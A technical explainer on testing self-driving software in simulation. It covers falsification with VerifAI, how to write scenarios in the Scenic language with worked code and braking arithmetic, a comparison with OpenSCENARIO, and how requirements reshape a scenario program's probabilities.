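# Simulation-based falsification and conformance testing of autonomous vehicles

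## How autonomous vehicles are tested in simulation

In simulation-based falsification, engineers connect a self-driving vehicle's driving software to a simulated world, state a safety requirement precisely enough for a computer to check, and run a program that searches for situations in which the simulated vehicle breaks the requirement. Conformance testing, a companion method, compares simulated runs with runs of the real vehicle and measures how closely they agree.

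Road testing alone is not enough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) repeats a standard estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. At least one fleet, Waymo's, has now driven about that far, according to the title of *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But the software changes over that distance, and a change can require new evidence. Road tests also expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. In a simulator, testers can have a child run into the road ten thousand times, on many computers at once, without putting anyone at risk.

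### The driving system and the simulator

Engineers usually divide driving software by function. Perception detects objects and road features from camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser range measurements). Localization estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving, and prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

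Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a basic modular driving system to try out their new simulator, CARLA. A neural network labelled each pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or static object. A rule-based planner with five states, such as "left-turn" and "hazard-stop", set a series of nearby target points, and a simple feedback controller steered towards them at about 20 km/h.

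End-to-end systems, at the other extreme, use one learned model to map sensor data to driving decisions. Some current systems lie in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such design, in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories for the vehicle, and a separate layer checks those trajectories.

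The system under test can be the full driving system or only part of it, such as a planner that receives exact object positions instead of perception's estimates. This choice limits the conclusions a test can support. A planner tested this way may do very well in simulated fog, but the result is not evidence about driving in fog because the test leaves out fog's effect on perception.

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Its server runs the simulated world, and a client sends driving commands to the server and receives sensor readings. The 2017 version offered two small towns with 4.3 km of road in total, 18 combinations of weather and light, and a basic controller that made other cars keep to their lanes and obey traffic lights. Pedestrians usually kept to sidewalks and crossings but could step into the road anywhere. CARLA also provides data that are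 hard to get from a road test: the exact position and outline of every moving object, the force of any collision, and the share of the vehicle's footprint that overlaps a sidewalk or an oncoming lane. Because these data are exact, a computer can evaluate thousands of runs without human help.

CARLA has since developed along two lines. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the first, which moved to a newer graphics engine. The second stays on the older engine. Its additions include left-hand traffic, wheelchair users and the re-rendering of real places from recorded sensor data, according to *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025).

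### Closed-loop simulation and replay

The easiest way to test driving software is open-loop testing, which plays the software a recording of a human's drive and compares its output with what the driver did. The software's decisions have no effect on the next input. Suppose the software steers slightly too far left, enough to drift 10 cm every second. In an open-loop test the error stays tiny, because each new image comes from a car that a human kept in the middle of the lane. If the software were steering, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds, and its cameras would show the road from an angle that may be missing from the training data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds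 that these tests often penalize a valid alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, because the recorded driver chose differently.

In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's actions change its position and therefore its next sensor readings. Falsifying a whole driving system depends on this feedback, because a crash usually results from a series of decisions.

In a partly interactive simulation, the ego vehicle (the one that the system under test drives) moves freely while all other traffic repeats a recording. Waymo likens this to "stepping into a video replay", with traffic that does not react to what the vehicle does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, rebuilt recorded drives as interactive simulations and ran four end-to-end planners through them, once with replayed traffic and once with the same cars on the same routes but able to brake. Under replay, 39 to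 47% of runs ended in a collision. Most of these were not the planner's fault, because a recorded car had driven into an ego vehicle that was no longer where it had been in the recording. Over 656 paired runs, reactive traffic cut collisions of this kind from 195 to 9.

Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 in replay to 139 with reactive cars. The paper's abstract presents this as replay under-counting the planner's own errors, but the difference is within statistical noise. The ranking of the four planners did not change. Replay was therefore misleading mainly about why the vehicles crashed, which testers need to know to find faults. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive cars behave like real ones.

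Some newer simulators generate the world as the vehicle drives. Waymo (2026) says its World Model responds to specific driving inputs, so engineers can rerun an encounter and see whether the vehicle could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

### Scenes, scenarios and test cases

The international standard *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (ISO, 2022) defines a *scene* as a snapshot of all the entities involved and the relations between them. In its example, the ego vehicle is cruising and a pedestrian is about to cross.

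A *scenario* unfolds over time. For example, a pedestrian sets off, the vehicle slows and stops, and the pedestrian reaches the far side. ISO uses the word for a sequence of scenes, while Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, use it for a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the road users in them. Falsification needs the second, wider sense because a search must have something to vary. "A pedestrian steps out in front of the ego vehicle" is therefore a scenario, with the speeds, distance and light left open. A *scenario program* is code that specifies the possible values and their probabilities. In *David vs. Goliath* (2025), for instance, a single script about a Volkswagen van and a Toyota Prius yields four different CARLA simulations.

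Fixing every open value gives a *test case*. For example, the ego vehicle travels at 40 km/h, the pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead, and it is dusk. Running the test case produces a *trace*, a time-stamped record of positions, speeds and other quantities. If the vehicle takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the trace shows it stopping after 3.2 seconds, about 1.5 m short of the pedestrian.

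The *specification*, a precise requirement on traces, determines whether that is acceptable. An example is "The ego vehicle always stays more than 2 m from any pedestrian." The run above violates this specification even though the vehicle hit nobody, so the test case is a *counterexample*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the *operational design domain* as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of place, weather and time of day. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), caps automated valet parking at 30 km/h, so a valet parking system's domain might be a single car park at speeds up to that limit. A simulated crash on a snowy motorway would not count as a failure of such a system, because the motorway is outside its domain.

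### One pass through the test loop

VerifAI, a software toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, automates the search. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) demonstrate it in *VERIFAI* on a small problem in which a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the lane. The ego vehicle changes lanes when a neural network estimates that the cones are less than 15 m away.

The tester first writes the scenario program. It places the cones and the cars but does not fix their exact positions and orientations, the colour of the broken-down car, or the ego vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time. A *sampler*, the algorithm that chooses test cases, picks a value for each. VerifAI sends those values to the simulator, which runs the drive and returns the trace.

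Next, a monitor scores the trace against the specification, here a formula that requires a minimum distance from the cones and no overshoot during the lane change. The score, called *robustness*, is positive when the trace satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it. For a simple distance rule, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) subtracts the required distance from the actual distance at every moment and takes the lowest result. The pedestrian run, with a distance of 1.5 m instead of the required 2 m, scores −0.5 m.

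If the score is negative, VerifAI stores the test case in an error table, with one row per counterexample and one column per open value. Then the sampler chooses again. A passive sampler ignores earlier results, while an active one uses their scores to guide its choices. For example, if the car cleared the cones by only ten centimetres in one run, an active sampler is more likely to try similar cases. The loop repeats until the tester has enough counterexamples or runs out of computing time.

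In this experiment, the search found a fault that few people would have thought to test for. When the broken-down car was orange, the network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the ego vehicle began its lane change too late and hit the car.

### Proof, mileage and image accuracy

A search that finds no counterexample has not proved that none exists. Seshia describes verification as ending in either a yes with a proof or a no with a counterexample, and falsification can produce only the counterexample. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so its only evidence comes from the simulations it has run. If violations make up 1% of the possible test cases, then 100 independent random draws will miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A good active sampler improves the odds of finding a violation.

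Falsification also differs from accumulating simulated miles, of which Waymo reports tens of billions. Such a total is informative about everyday risk only if the simulated traffic resembles everyday traffic, including its long uneventful stretches. A falsification tool instead concentrates its runs on situations likely to cause failures. Fremont and colleagues describe a sampler that starts from one distribution and shifts it step by step towards values that tend to make the system fail. If 40 of 1,000 such runs end in a violation, the 4% rate doesn't estimate how often passengers would meet the same failure, because the search favoured failing cases.

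This kind of testing is more easily confused with measuring image accuracy, because the Berkeley work began with that. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) generated road scenes, rendered them as still images with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and counted how well a neural network detected the cars. No vehicle moved, so errors had no consequences, which are what a closed-loop test measures. With the cones, misjudging the distance by five metres changes nothing at 60 m, since 55 m is still far above the 15 m threshold, but at 18 m the same error can trigger the lane change early. Dreossi and colleagues give another reason for judging perception by its consequences: formally specifying what a network should do with raw pixels is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, whereas "do not hit the cones" is easy to state.

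Good detection does not guarantee good driving. When Li and colleagues started one planner 3 m to the side of the recorded path, it kept at least 94% of its detection accuracy, but its driving score fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

### Origin of the tools

Researchers used falsification on other control systems before they applied it to self-driving cars. Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), two toolboxes for the engineering software MATLAB, searched models of control systems for inputs that would violate a temporal-logic formula, a requirement about how quantities may change over time. Both already used robustness to guide the search. The inputs were typically a few signals, such as throttle and brake over time. A car that drives by camera takes in millions of pixels, and hardly any random arrangement of pixels looks like a street. In 2017 Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé, who wrote Breach, and Sanjit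 Seshia published a way to extend falsification to systems with machine-learning components. Their method searched over meaningful features, such as the position and colour of a car, and the simulator produced the pixels. This required a convenient way to describe such features. Scenic, a programming language for the purpose, appeared as a Berkeley technical report in April 2018, and VerifAI combined it with samplers and a monitor in 2019. The first version of Scenic described only scenes; the 2020 version added behaviour over time and gave scenario programs direct access to VerifAI's samplers. By then Fremont and colleagues had applied the language to an aircraft navigation system from Boeing and to Apollo, an autonomous driving platform that they tested both in simulation and on a real track.

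## Writing a driving scenario as a program

If a tester chose the positions and directions of a dozen cars completely at random, most scenes would be useless because cars would overlap or face sideways. Fremont and colleagues designed the Scenic language so that a short program could describe the sensible arrangements and randomize the remaining details. Scenic is built on Python and reads much like it, but almost any value can be random. The running example here is a badly parked car that pulls out as the ego vehicle approaches.

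### Placing a badly parked car

The simplest driving program creates two cars:

```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

ego = new Car
new Car
```

The first line names a file that describes the road network. The second loads a *world model*, a library that defines the objects and actions for one application or simulator. Scenic itself contains only general geometry and does not define cars or lanes.

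The program gives neither car a position, yet both appear on a road and face along it. Their class, `Car`, supplies default values. In slightly simplified form, the class that Fremont and colleagues wrote for *Grand Theft Auto V* looks like this in current syntax:

```
class Car:
    position: new Point on road
    parentOrientation: roadDirection at self.position
    model: CarModel.defaultModel()
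    width: self.model.width
    length: self.model.length
```

Here `road` is a *region*, a set of points in space, and `new Point on road` picks one of those points uniformly at random. `roadDirection` is a *vector field*, which assigns a direction to every point, in this case the direction traffic should flow. Scenic evaluates the defaults separately for each new car, so the two cars get different positions.

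To park the second car, the tester replaces its default position:

```
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
parkedCar = new Car left of spot by 0.5
```

An `OrientedPoint` has a position and a direction but no body. Scenic places this one at random on the part of the curb that the ego vehicle can see. Because the curb region includes the road's direction, "left of spot" means "out into the road" (where traffic keeps right), whichever way the street runs on the map.

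Now the car is parked neatly. To park it badly, the tester adds an angle:

```
badAngle = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parkedCar = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

`Uniform` picks one of the listed values and `Range` picks a number from an interval, so the car points 10 to 20 degrees to the left or right of the road's direction. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north, and a car on an east–west street would stand almost across the road.

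### How Scenic orders the specifiers

*Specifiers* are phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing badAngle`. Fremont and colleagues modelled them on ordinary speech, which has many ways to say where a car is, such as 3 m west of the taxi, 3 m to the taxi's left, one lane to its left, or 10 m along the road from it. "West" requires only the taxi's position, "to its left" also requires the direction the taxi faces, and "along the road" requires the shape of the road.

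Some also depend on the object that the program is placing. "Half a metre left of the curb" describes the gap between the curb and the side of the car, but Scenic stores the position of the car's centre. To find the centre it needs the width, and to find the width it needs the model. A bus 2.5 m wide has its centre 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 m from the curb, while a car 1.8 m wide has its centre at 1.4 m. In most programming languages the tester would have to choose the model first, calculate the offset and pass both to the function that creates the car. In Scenic, one statement is enough:

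```
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    with model CarModel.models['BUS']
```

The two specifiers can be written in either order. According to Scenic's *Specifiers Reference*, Scenic first finds the one specifier that determines each property of the new object, or uses the class's default if there is none. It then builds a graph with an arrow from each specifier to those that use its result, and follows the arrows to evaluate the model first, then the width, then the position. If the arrows form a loop, Scenic reports an error. This happens with `new Car left of (0, 0), facing toward ego`, where the position depends on the car's direction and the direction depends on its position.

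Two specifiers can also set the same property. In `new Car ahead of taxi by 100, on road`, the first would align the new car with the taxi and the second with the road. Each has a numbered priority, and `on road` takes precedence, which is sensible if the road bends within those 100 m. An explicit `with` overrides both, and equal priorities cause an error.

### Weather, roads and requirements

Scenic passes conditions such as weather and time of day to the simulator as *global parameters*:

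```
param weather = Discrete({'clear': 3, 'rain': 1})
param time = Range(8, 20)

twoLane = filter(lambda r: len(r.lanes) == 2, network.roads)
street = Uniform(*twoLane)
ego = new Car on street
```

The weights given to `Discrete` make it rain in a quarter of the scenes. The names of the weather types and the units of time depend on the simulator. In their experiments with *Grand Theft Auto V*, Fremont and colleagues used the game's 14 weather types and 13 of its car models, and based the car colours on real-world statistics.

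The last three lines put the ego vehicle on a randomly chosen two-lane road. They use `filter` because Scenic doesn't allow an ordinary `if` to depend on a random value, a restriction that makes sampling more efficient. They also give every two-lane road the same chance of being chosen, regardless of length. The default, `new Point on road`, picks a point uniformly from the whole road surface, so the ego vehicle would start more often on long, wide roads.

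Often it is easier to state a condition than to construct scenes that meet it. For this, Scenic has `require`:

```
require (distance to parkedCar) > 20
require[0.5] parkedCar can see ego
```

The first line is a *hard requirement*. If the parked car is within 20 m of the ego vehicle, Scenic discards the scene and draws another. The second is a *soft requirement*, which Scenic enforces with probability 0.5, so the condition holds in at least half of the scenes. Soft requirements are useful for training data, for example to ensure that 90% of the images show a car on the right-hand side of the road.

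Hard requirements let a tester describe a scenario without computing where on the map it can occur. For example, to put an oncoming car 20 to 40 m ahead of the ego vehicle without `require`, the program would have to find every place on the map where this is possible, excluding one-way streets. With `require`, the program can put the ego vehicle anywhere and require that the other car face towards it.

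Scenic automatically requires that objects do not overlap and that they stay within their assigned region. These requirements can have effects that the tester did not intend. In the badly parked car program, `left of spot by 0.5` allows for the car's width but not for its angle. A car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long has its centre 1.5 m from the curb, but when turned by 20 degrees it extends about 1.7 m from its centre towards the curb, so one corner sticks out about 0.2 m past it. If the permitted region ends at the curb, Scenic discards the scene, and the remaining cars are parked at smaller angles than the program appears to specify.

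Testers can also start from a single known scene and vary it. The statement `mutate parkedCar` adds random noise to the car's position and direction, with standard deviations of 1 m and 5 degrees, and `mutate parkedCar by 2` doubles both. Scenic adds the noise before it checks the requirements, so a mutated car still can't overlap another. To explore a failure quickly, a tester can write down the scene in which the system failed, mutate it, and see whether nearby scenes fail too.

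### Behaviour over time

So far the parked car just sits there. To make it pull out, the tester gives it a *behaviour*, a function that runs alongside the simulation. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, a tutorial on the subject, uses one much like this:

```
behavior PullOut(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()

parkedCar = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
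    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut
```

Simulated time advances in short steps. At each step, every behaviour runs until it reaches `wait`, which means "do nothing for now", or `take`, which performs an action such as braking. Scenic sends the chosen actions to the simulator, which moves the world forward by one step, and then Scenic reads back the new positions and speeds. The parked car therefore responds to what the ego vehicle does, pulling out later if the ego vehicle slows down.

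Inside a behaviour, `if` and `while` conditions may depend on random values, because Scenic draws those values during the simulation. A braking distance set to `Range(4, 7)` at the top of the behaviour stays the same throughout the run, while a braking strength drawn inside the loop varies slightly at every step.

Real drivers also break off one task to deal with another, and Scenic represents this with *interrupts*:

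```
behavior CarefulDriver(gap=25):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToNextObstacle() < gap:
        do Overtake()
    interrupt when self.timeToCollision() < 3:
        do AvoidCollision()
```

Scenic checks both conditions at every time step, and the lower one takes precedence. If a collision threatens while a car is overtaking, the car first avoids the collision, then finishes overtaking, and then goes back to following its lane. But if the car swerves onto the shoulder to avoid the collision, it has no lane to follow. A behaviour can guard against this with an *invariant*, a condition such as `self in road` that must hold at every step while the behaviour runs. If the invariant fails, Scenic rejects the simulation, unless the program specifies a recovery, such as steering back onto the road.

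Requirements can cover a whole simulation as well as its first scene. In the example, the ego vehicle might turn off before it reaches the parked car, and then nothing of interest happens. The line `require eventually (distance from ego to parkedCar) < 15` discards such runs. For conditions that need counting or memory, the tester can write a *monitor*, which runs like a behaviour but controls no vehicle:

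```
monitor LimitTimeInIntersection(car, limit=100):
    steps = 0
    while True:
        require steps <= limit
        if car in intersection:
            steps += 1
        wait

require monitor LimitTimeInIntersection(ego)
```

A `require` statement defines which runs count as examples of the intended scenario, and Scenic discards any run that violates it. If a tester wrote `require always (distance from ego to parkedCar) > 2` as a safety rule, Scenic would discard the runs that falsification is meant to find. The safety rule belongs in the formula that VerifAI checks against each trace.

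### Combining scenarios

Once the parked car works, a tester will want to reuse it. A `scenario` block gives it a name and adjustable settings:

```
scenario ParkedCar(gap=0.5):
    precondition: ego.laneGroup._shoulder != None
    setup:
        spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
        parkedCar = new Car left of spot by gap

scenario Main():
    setup:
        ego = new Car
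    compose:
        do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.25)
```

`Main` creates the ego vehicle and two parked cars, one closer to the curb than the other. The two scenarios run at the same time because both names follow a single `do`. If each had its own `do` on a separate line, the second would start after the first ended.

A program can also pick events at random. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, `do choose` considers only scenarios whose preconditions hold at that moment. When all three scenarios in `do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}` are possible, a car runs a red light half the time. On a road with no shoulder, the parked car is ruled out, and the probability of a red-light runner rises to two-thirds. The mix of events therefore depends on the map as well as the weights.

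Two scenarios may need the same car to do different things. Suppose that in one scenario the ego vehicle follows another car, and in a second a parked car pulls out in front of both. The lead car's behaviour from the first scenario may not be able to handle this. An `override` statement replaces that behaviour while the second scenario runs and restores it afterwards.

### What changed in Scenic 3

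Earlier versions of Scenic described a flat world, in which a bridge and the road beneath it occupied the same points. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues introduced Scenic 3 in 2023, which represents positions and directions in three dimensions. It can also represent the exact shapes of objects, which earlier versions treated as boxes.

The change to visibility may be the most useful for driving tests. In Scenic 2, `ego can see pedestrian` was true whenever the pedestrian was close enough and within the ego vehicle's field of view, even if a van stood between them. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer to account for such obstacles, so a tester can now directly specify a pedestrian hidden behind the parked car.

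For requirements on whole simulations, Scenic 2 offered only `always` and `eventually`. Scenic 3 also accepts any other formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, `require car2 not in intersection until car1 in intersection` requires car1 to arrive first.

Older programs need changes to run in version 3, which requires the word `new` before each object. A monitor now has no effect until a `require monitor` statement activates it. Two other changes can alter the scenes a program generates without causing an error message. Objects no longer have to be visible from the ego vehicle by default, and `left of` another object now takes both objects' sizes into account.

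The latest release on the Python Package Index is Scenic 3.1.1. Version 3.1.0 added an interface to the MetaDrive driving simulator, experimental support for sensors, and the statements `wait for` and `wait until`. It also fixed a bug, relevant to the next example, that made a car's initial velocity zero in Scenic 3.0 even if the program gave it a speed.

### A worked example: braking for a pedestrian

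The following scenario is simple enough to solve by hand. A car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane and stays there. The car reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. The road is wet with probability 0.2, and the pedestrian is between 16 and 46 m ahead, with every distance equally likely.

```
param map = localPath('straight_road.xodr')
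model scenic.domains.driving.model

STEP = 0.1                          # seconds per time step
wet = Discrete({0: 0.8, 1: 0.2})    # 1 means a wet road
braking = 7 - 3 * wet               # 7 or 4 m/s²
gap = Range(16, 46)                 # metres
param wetRoad = wet

behavior HoldSpeed(v):
    while True:
        take SetSpeedAction(v)

behavior ReactThenBrake(v, braking):
    do HoldSpeed(v) for 0.5 seconds
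    while v > 0:
        slower = max(0, v - braking * STEP)
        take SetSpeedAction((v + slower) / 2)
        v = slower
    take SetSpeedAction(0)

ego = new Car at (2, 10), with speed 12,
    with behavior ReactThenBrake(12, braking)
ped = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by gap,
    with regionContainedIn road

record ped.position.y - ego.position.y - (ped.length + ego.length) / 2 as clearance
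terminate when ego.speed == 0
```

The simulation starts when the pedestrian steps out, so the pedestrian needs no behaviour. `ahead of ego by gap` measures from the front of the car to the near side of the pedestrian. Scenic normally confines pedestrians to sidewalks and crossings, and the line with `regionContainedIn` lifts that restriction. The `record` line stores the remaining distance at every step. In a real test the driving software would control the ego vehicle; here a simple behaviour stands in for it.

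The state of the road is random, so the program can't use `if` to choose between the two braking rates and instead calculates the rate as 7 − 3 × `wet`. Global parameters have no meaning within Scenic, so a parameter called `wetRoad` does not make the road slippery, and the program has to set the braking rate explicitly. The map is a single straight road running north, with the northbound lane centred on x = 2. On a winding road, a pedestrian 46 m straight ahead would more often be off the road than one 16 m ahead. Scenic would discard those off-road scenes, so the distances would no longer be equally likely.

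The stopping distance is the distance covered before the car reacts plus the distance covered while it brakes. For speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, it is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

On a dry road this comes to 12 × 0.5 + 144 / 14 = 6 + 10.3 = **16.3 m**. On a wet road it is 12 × 0.5 + 144 / 8 = 6 + 18 = **24 m**.

The car therefore hits the pedestrian on a dry road only if the gap is between 16 and 16.3 m, and on a wet road if it is between 16 and 24 m. With a gap of 20 m, the car stops 3.7 m short on the dry road but reaches the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s (about 20 km/h) on the wet road.

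Collisions on a dry road occur only in a narrow band, and a small inaccuracy in the simulation can eliminate them. At each step, the braking behaviour sets the car's speed to the average of its old and new speeds. A simpler program would set the new, lower speed. If the simulator moved the car at that speed for the whole step (0.1 s by default in Scenic's built-in simulator), the car would travel about 0.6 m less in total and stop after 15.7 m on a dry road. Every run on a dry road would end safely, and a tester would wrongly conclude that this car never hits the pedestrian in those conditions.

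### Scenic and OpenSCENARIO

The main alternatives to Scenic are two languages that ASAM, a car industry standards organisation, publishes under the name OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO XML describes a scenario in a structured file, with a list of road users and a "storyboard" of events. OpenSCENARIO DSL, short for domain-specific language, looks more like a programming language. It provides a small set of ready-made actors and actions, such as `vehicle.drive()`, from which ASAM expects users to build more complex scenarios.

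For falsification and for estimating failure rates, the most important difference between the languages is how they treat probability. Every Scenic program defines a probability distribution, and its requirements can refer to the finished scene, such as whether one car can see another. In OpenSCENARIO XML, the scenario file declares parameters and a separate file can assign distributions to them. That is enough for the pedestrian example, which has only two random quantities. But those distributions apply to individual numbers, and the format has no equivalent of discarding a scene because a van blocks the view. In the DSL, authors usually leave a value open by writing a constraint, such as a speed between 30 and 50 km/h. This defines which values are allowed but not how likely each one is, so two tools can draw quite different test cases from the same text.

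The languages also differ in how they handle geometry. Scenic's specifiers describe where things are at the start. Every later position results from the road users' actions, so to have a car in a particular place five seconds later, the tester must write a behaviour that takes it there or reject the runs in which it ends up elsewhere. The DSL lets a tester state the desired outcome directly, for instance that a car should be 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle at the end of a manoeuvre, and the tool then has to find a suitable movement. This is convenient for a cut-in, where the danger comes from the distance at the end of the lane change. XML can place vehicles by coordinates, by lane, or relative to one another. Both OpenSCENARIO languages describe a vehicle's extent by a box, whereas Scenic 3 works with exact shapes.

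All three can describe road users who react. In XML, an event starts when a condition becomes true, such as the ego vehicle coming within 15 m, and a controller then carries out the action. ASAM's *7.4 Actions* specifies that an action ends when its controller has finished, when another action overrides it, or when a stop trigger fires. In the DSL, every action signals its start, end and any failure, as ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* describes, and other parts of the scenario can respond to these signals. The badly parked car would be easy to write in either. Scenic is better for reactions that depend on earlier events, because a behaviour can contain its own variables, loops and random choices, and an interrupted manoeuvre continues from where it stopped.

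OpenSCENARIO has wider tool support than Scenic. Many commercial and open-source simulators can read its XML format, including CARLA through its companion program ScenarioRunner. According to ASAM's *8.4 Actions and modifiers*, the same DSL scenario code is meant to work with both simulators and physical test vehicles, although each vendor must build the connection. Scenic has one implementation, maintained mainly by university researchers. Its driving programs can run in CARLA, in the LGSVL simulator, whose active development LG ended in 2022, or in Scenic's simple built-in simulator. The 3.1.0 release notes list CARLA versions 0.9.9 to 0.9.16 as tested, but not the newer 0.10. However, Scenic connects directly to VerifAI's samplers, so a tester can move from a scenario program to an automated search without translating anything.

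## The probabilities a scenario program defines

A Scenic program specifies probabilities, such as the 20% chance of a wet road in the pedestrian example. The scenes it produces can have different probabilities, because a requirement may reject wet scenes more often than dry ones. To predict these probabilities, a tester has to know what a program outputs and how Scenic samples it.

### Scenes, policies and discarded runs

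Fremont and colleagues define the output as a pair. The first part is the starting scene, which assigns a value to every property of every object and to every global parameter. The second is a *policy*, a function that takes the simulation's history so far and returns the other road users' next actions. The policy, like the scene, can be random. In the badly parked car program, the scene fixes the car's position and angle, and the policy makes it pull out when the ego vehicle comes within 15 m.

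The simulator's physics produces the trajectories, which are not part of the pair, and the system under test drives the ego vehicle. A figure such as "6% of runs end in a collision" therefore applies to the program, the simulator and the driving software together.

To find the probability of a scene, first ignore every `require` line and let the program make its random choices. Then remove the scenes that violate a hard requirement, and scale up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. Statisticians call this *conditioning*. If p(s) is the probability of scene s before the requirements apply, and Z is the total probability of all scenes that satisfy them, then

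p(s | requirements) = p(s) / Z if s satisfies the requirements, and 0 otherwise.

For example, `x = Range(0, 1)` followed by `require x > 0.5` makes x uniform between 0.5 and 1. The probability Z that the requirement holds is one half, so the density at every remaining value doubles.

Scenic samples a random value once per scene, even if the program uses it several times, so two cars that both face `wiggle` degrees off the road direction always have the same angle. Writing `resample(wiggle)` for the second car gives it an independent one. Scenic runs top-level code only once, when it compiles the program. If a tester draws a braking rate with Python's own random-number function instead of `Range`, all the scenes share a single rate.

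### How a requirement changes the weather

In the pedestrian program, some collisions are unavoidable because the pedestrian steps out closer than the car's stopping distance. A tester who only cares about avoidable collisions might add one line:

```
require gap > 12 * 0.5 + 12 * 12 / (2 * braking)
```

The gap is uniform between 16 and 46 m. On a dry road the car needs 16.3 m to stop, so 99% of dry scenes survive. On a wet road it needs 24 m, and only 73% survive. The new share of wet roads is

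0.2 × 0.733 / (0.2 × 0.733 + 0.8 × 0.990) = **0.156**.

The requirement lowers the share of rainy scenes from 20% to under 16%, although it contains no condition on rain. Rain and the gap were independent without it, but now the average gap is 35 m on wet roads and 31 m on dry ones.

The mix of road types can shift much more. CARLA's Scenic tutorial includes the line `require (distance to intersection) > 80`, which keeps scenes more than 80 m from any intersection. Suppose a map has nine 200 m streets for every 800 m road, all with an intersection at each end, and the program picks a street or road at random and then a point along it. Only the middle 40 m of a short street qualifies, or 20% of its length, compared with 80% of a long road. The requirement therefore raises the share of scenes on long roads from 10% to 31%. Streets shorter than 160 m never appear. If the long roads also have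 higher speed limits, the requirement also shifts the test toward faster driving.

Scenic's built-in checks for overlap and containment have the same effect. If a random spot has room for a car 90% of the time and for a bus 60% of the time, a program that chooses between them with equal probability produces a bus in 40% of accepted scenes. A `do choose` statement can also remove scenes, because Scenic rejects the simulation if none of the options is possible at that moment.

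When requirements apply to a whole simulation, the system under test also affects which runs are valid. Suppose the parked car starts 50 to 150 m ahead, the run lasts ten seconds, and the program requires the ego vehicle to come within 15 m of it. Software that always drives at 12 m/s covers 120 m, so 85% of its runs are valid. More cautious software slows to 8 m/s in the rain and covers only 80 m, so 45% of its wet runs are valid. If it rains in 20% of the starting scenes, rain makes up 20% of the first system's valid runs and about 12% of the second's. A comparison of their overall failure rates would favour the cautious system partly because fewer of its valid runs, as a proportion, took place in rain.

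To keep rain at a fixed share of the runs, a tester can split the program into a wet version and a dry one and choose how many valid runs to collect from each. If the survival rates are known, the tester can adjust the weight instead. In the pedestrian example, a weight of 0.252 for wet roads restores their final share to 20%.

### When Scenic tosses the coin

A soft requirement, `require[p] B`, may or may not make condition B hold with probability at least p, depending on when Scenic determines whether to enforce the requirement.

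Suppose a condition holds in 20% of unconstrained scenes, and Scenic randomly decides once per requested scene whether to enforce it, with probability p = 0.5. The condition holds in every scene where Scenic enforces it and in 20% of the others, so the overall share is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Now suppose Scenic tosses the coin again after every rejection. Out of 100 attempts, 20 satisfy the condition and are accepted regardless of the coin. The other 80 are accepted only if the coin switches the requirement off, which happens in 40 of them. The condition therefore holds in 20 of the 60 accepted attempts, or 0.33, well below the guaranteed one half.

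Scenic's documentation page *Scene Generation* shows that the share is 0.6, because Scenic decides which soft requirements to enforce in step 1 and returns only to step 2 after rejecting a sample. The definition in Fremont and colleagues' paper, read literally, gives 0.33 because it treats the coin toss as part of a run, discards runs that violate a requirement, and renormalizes. Unlike the literal definition, the documented procedure satisfies the guarantee of "at least p".

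Neither procedure makes p the final share of scenes that satisfy the condition. Under Scenic's procedure, a condition that holds in a fraction q of unconstrained scenes ends up holding in a fraction p + (1 − p)q. For the condition that holds in 20% of unconstrained scenes, a tester who wants exactly half the scenes to satisfy it can write `require[0.375]`.

### Rejection sampling and pruning

Scenic's discard-and-redraw method, *rejection sampling*, works for any condition a computer can check and samples from exactly the right distribution. It takes 1/Z attempts on average to produce a scene, where Z is the probability that a drawn scene meets every requirement. If ten independent requirements each hold half the time, that average is 1,024 attempts.

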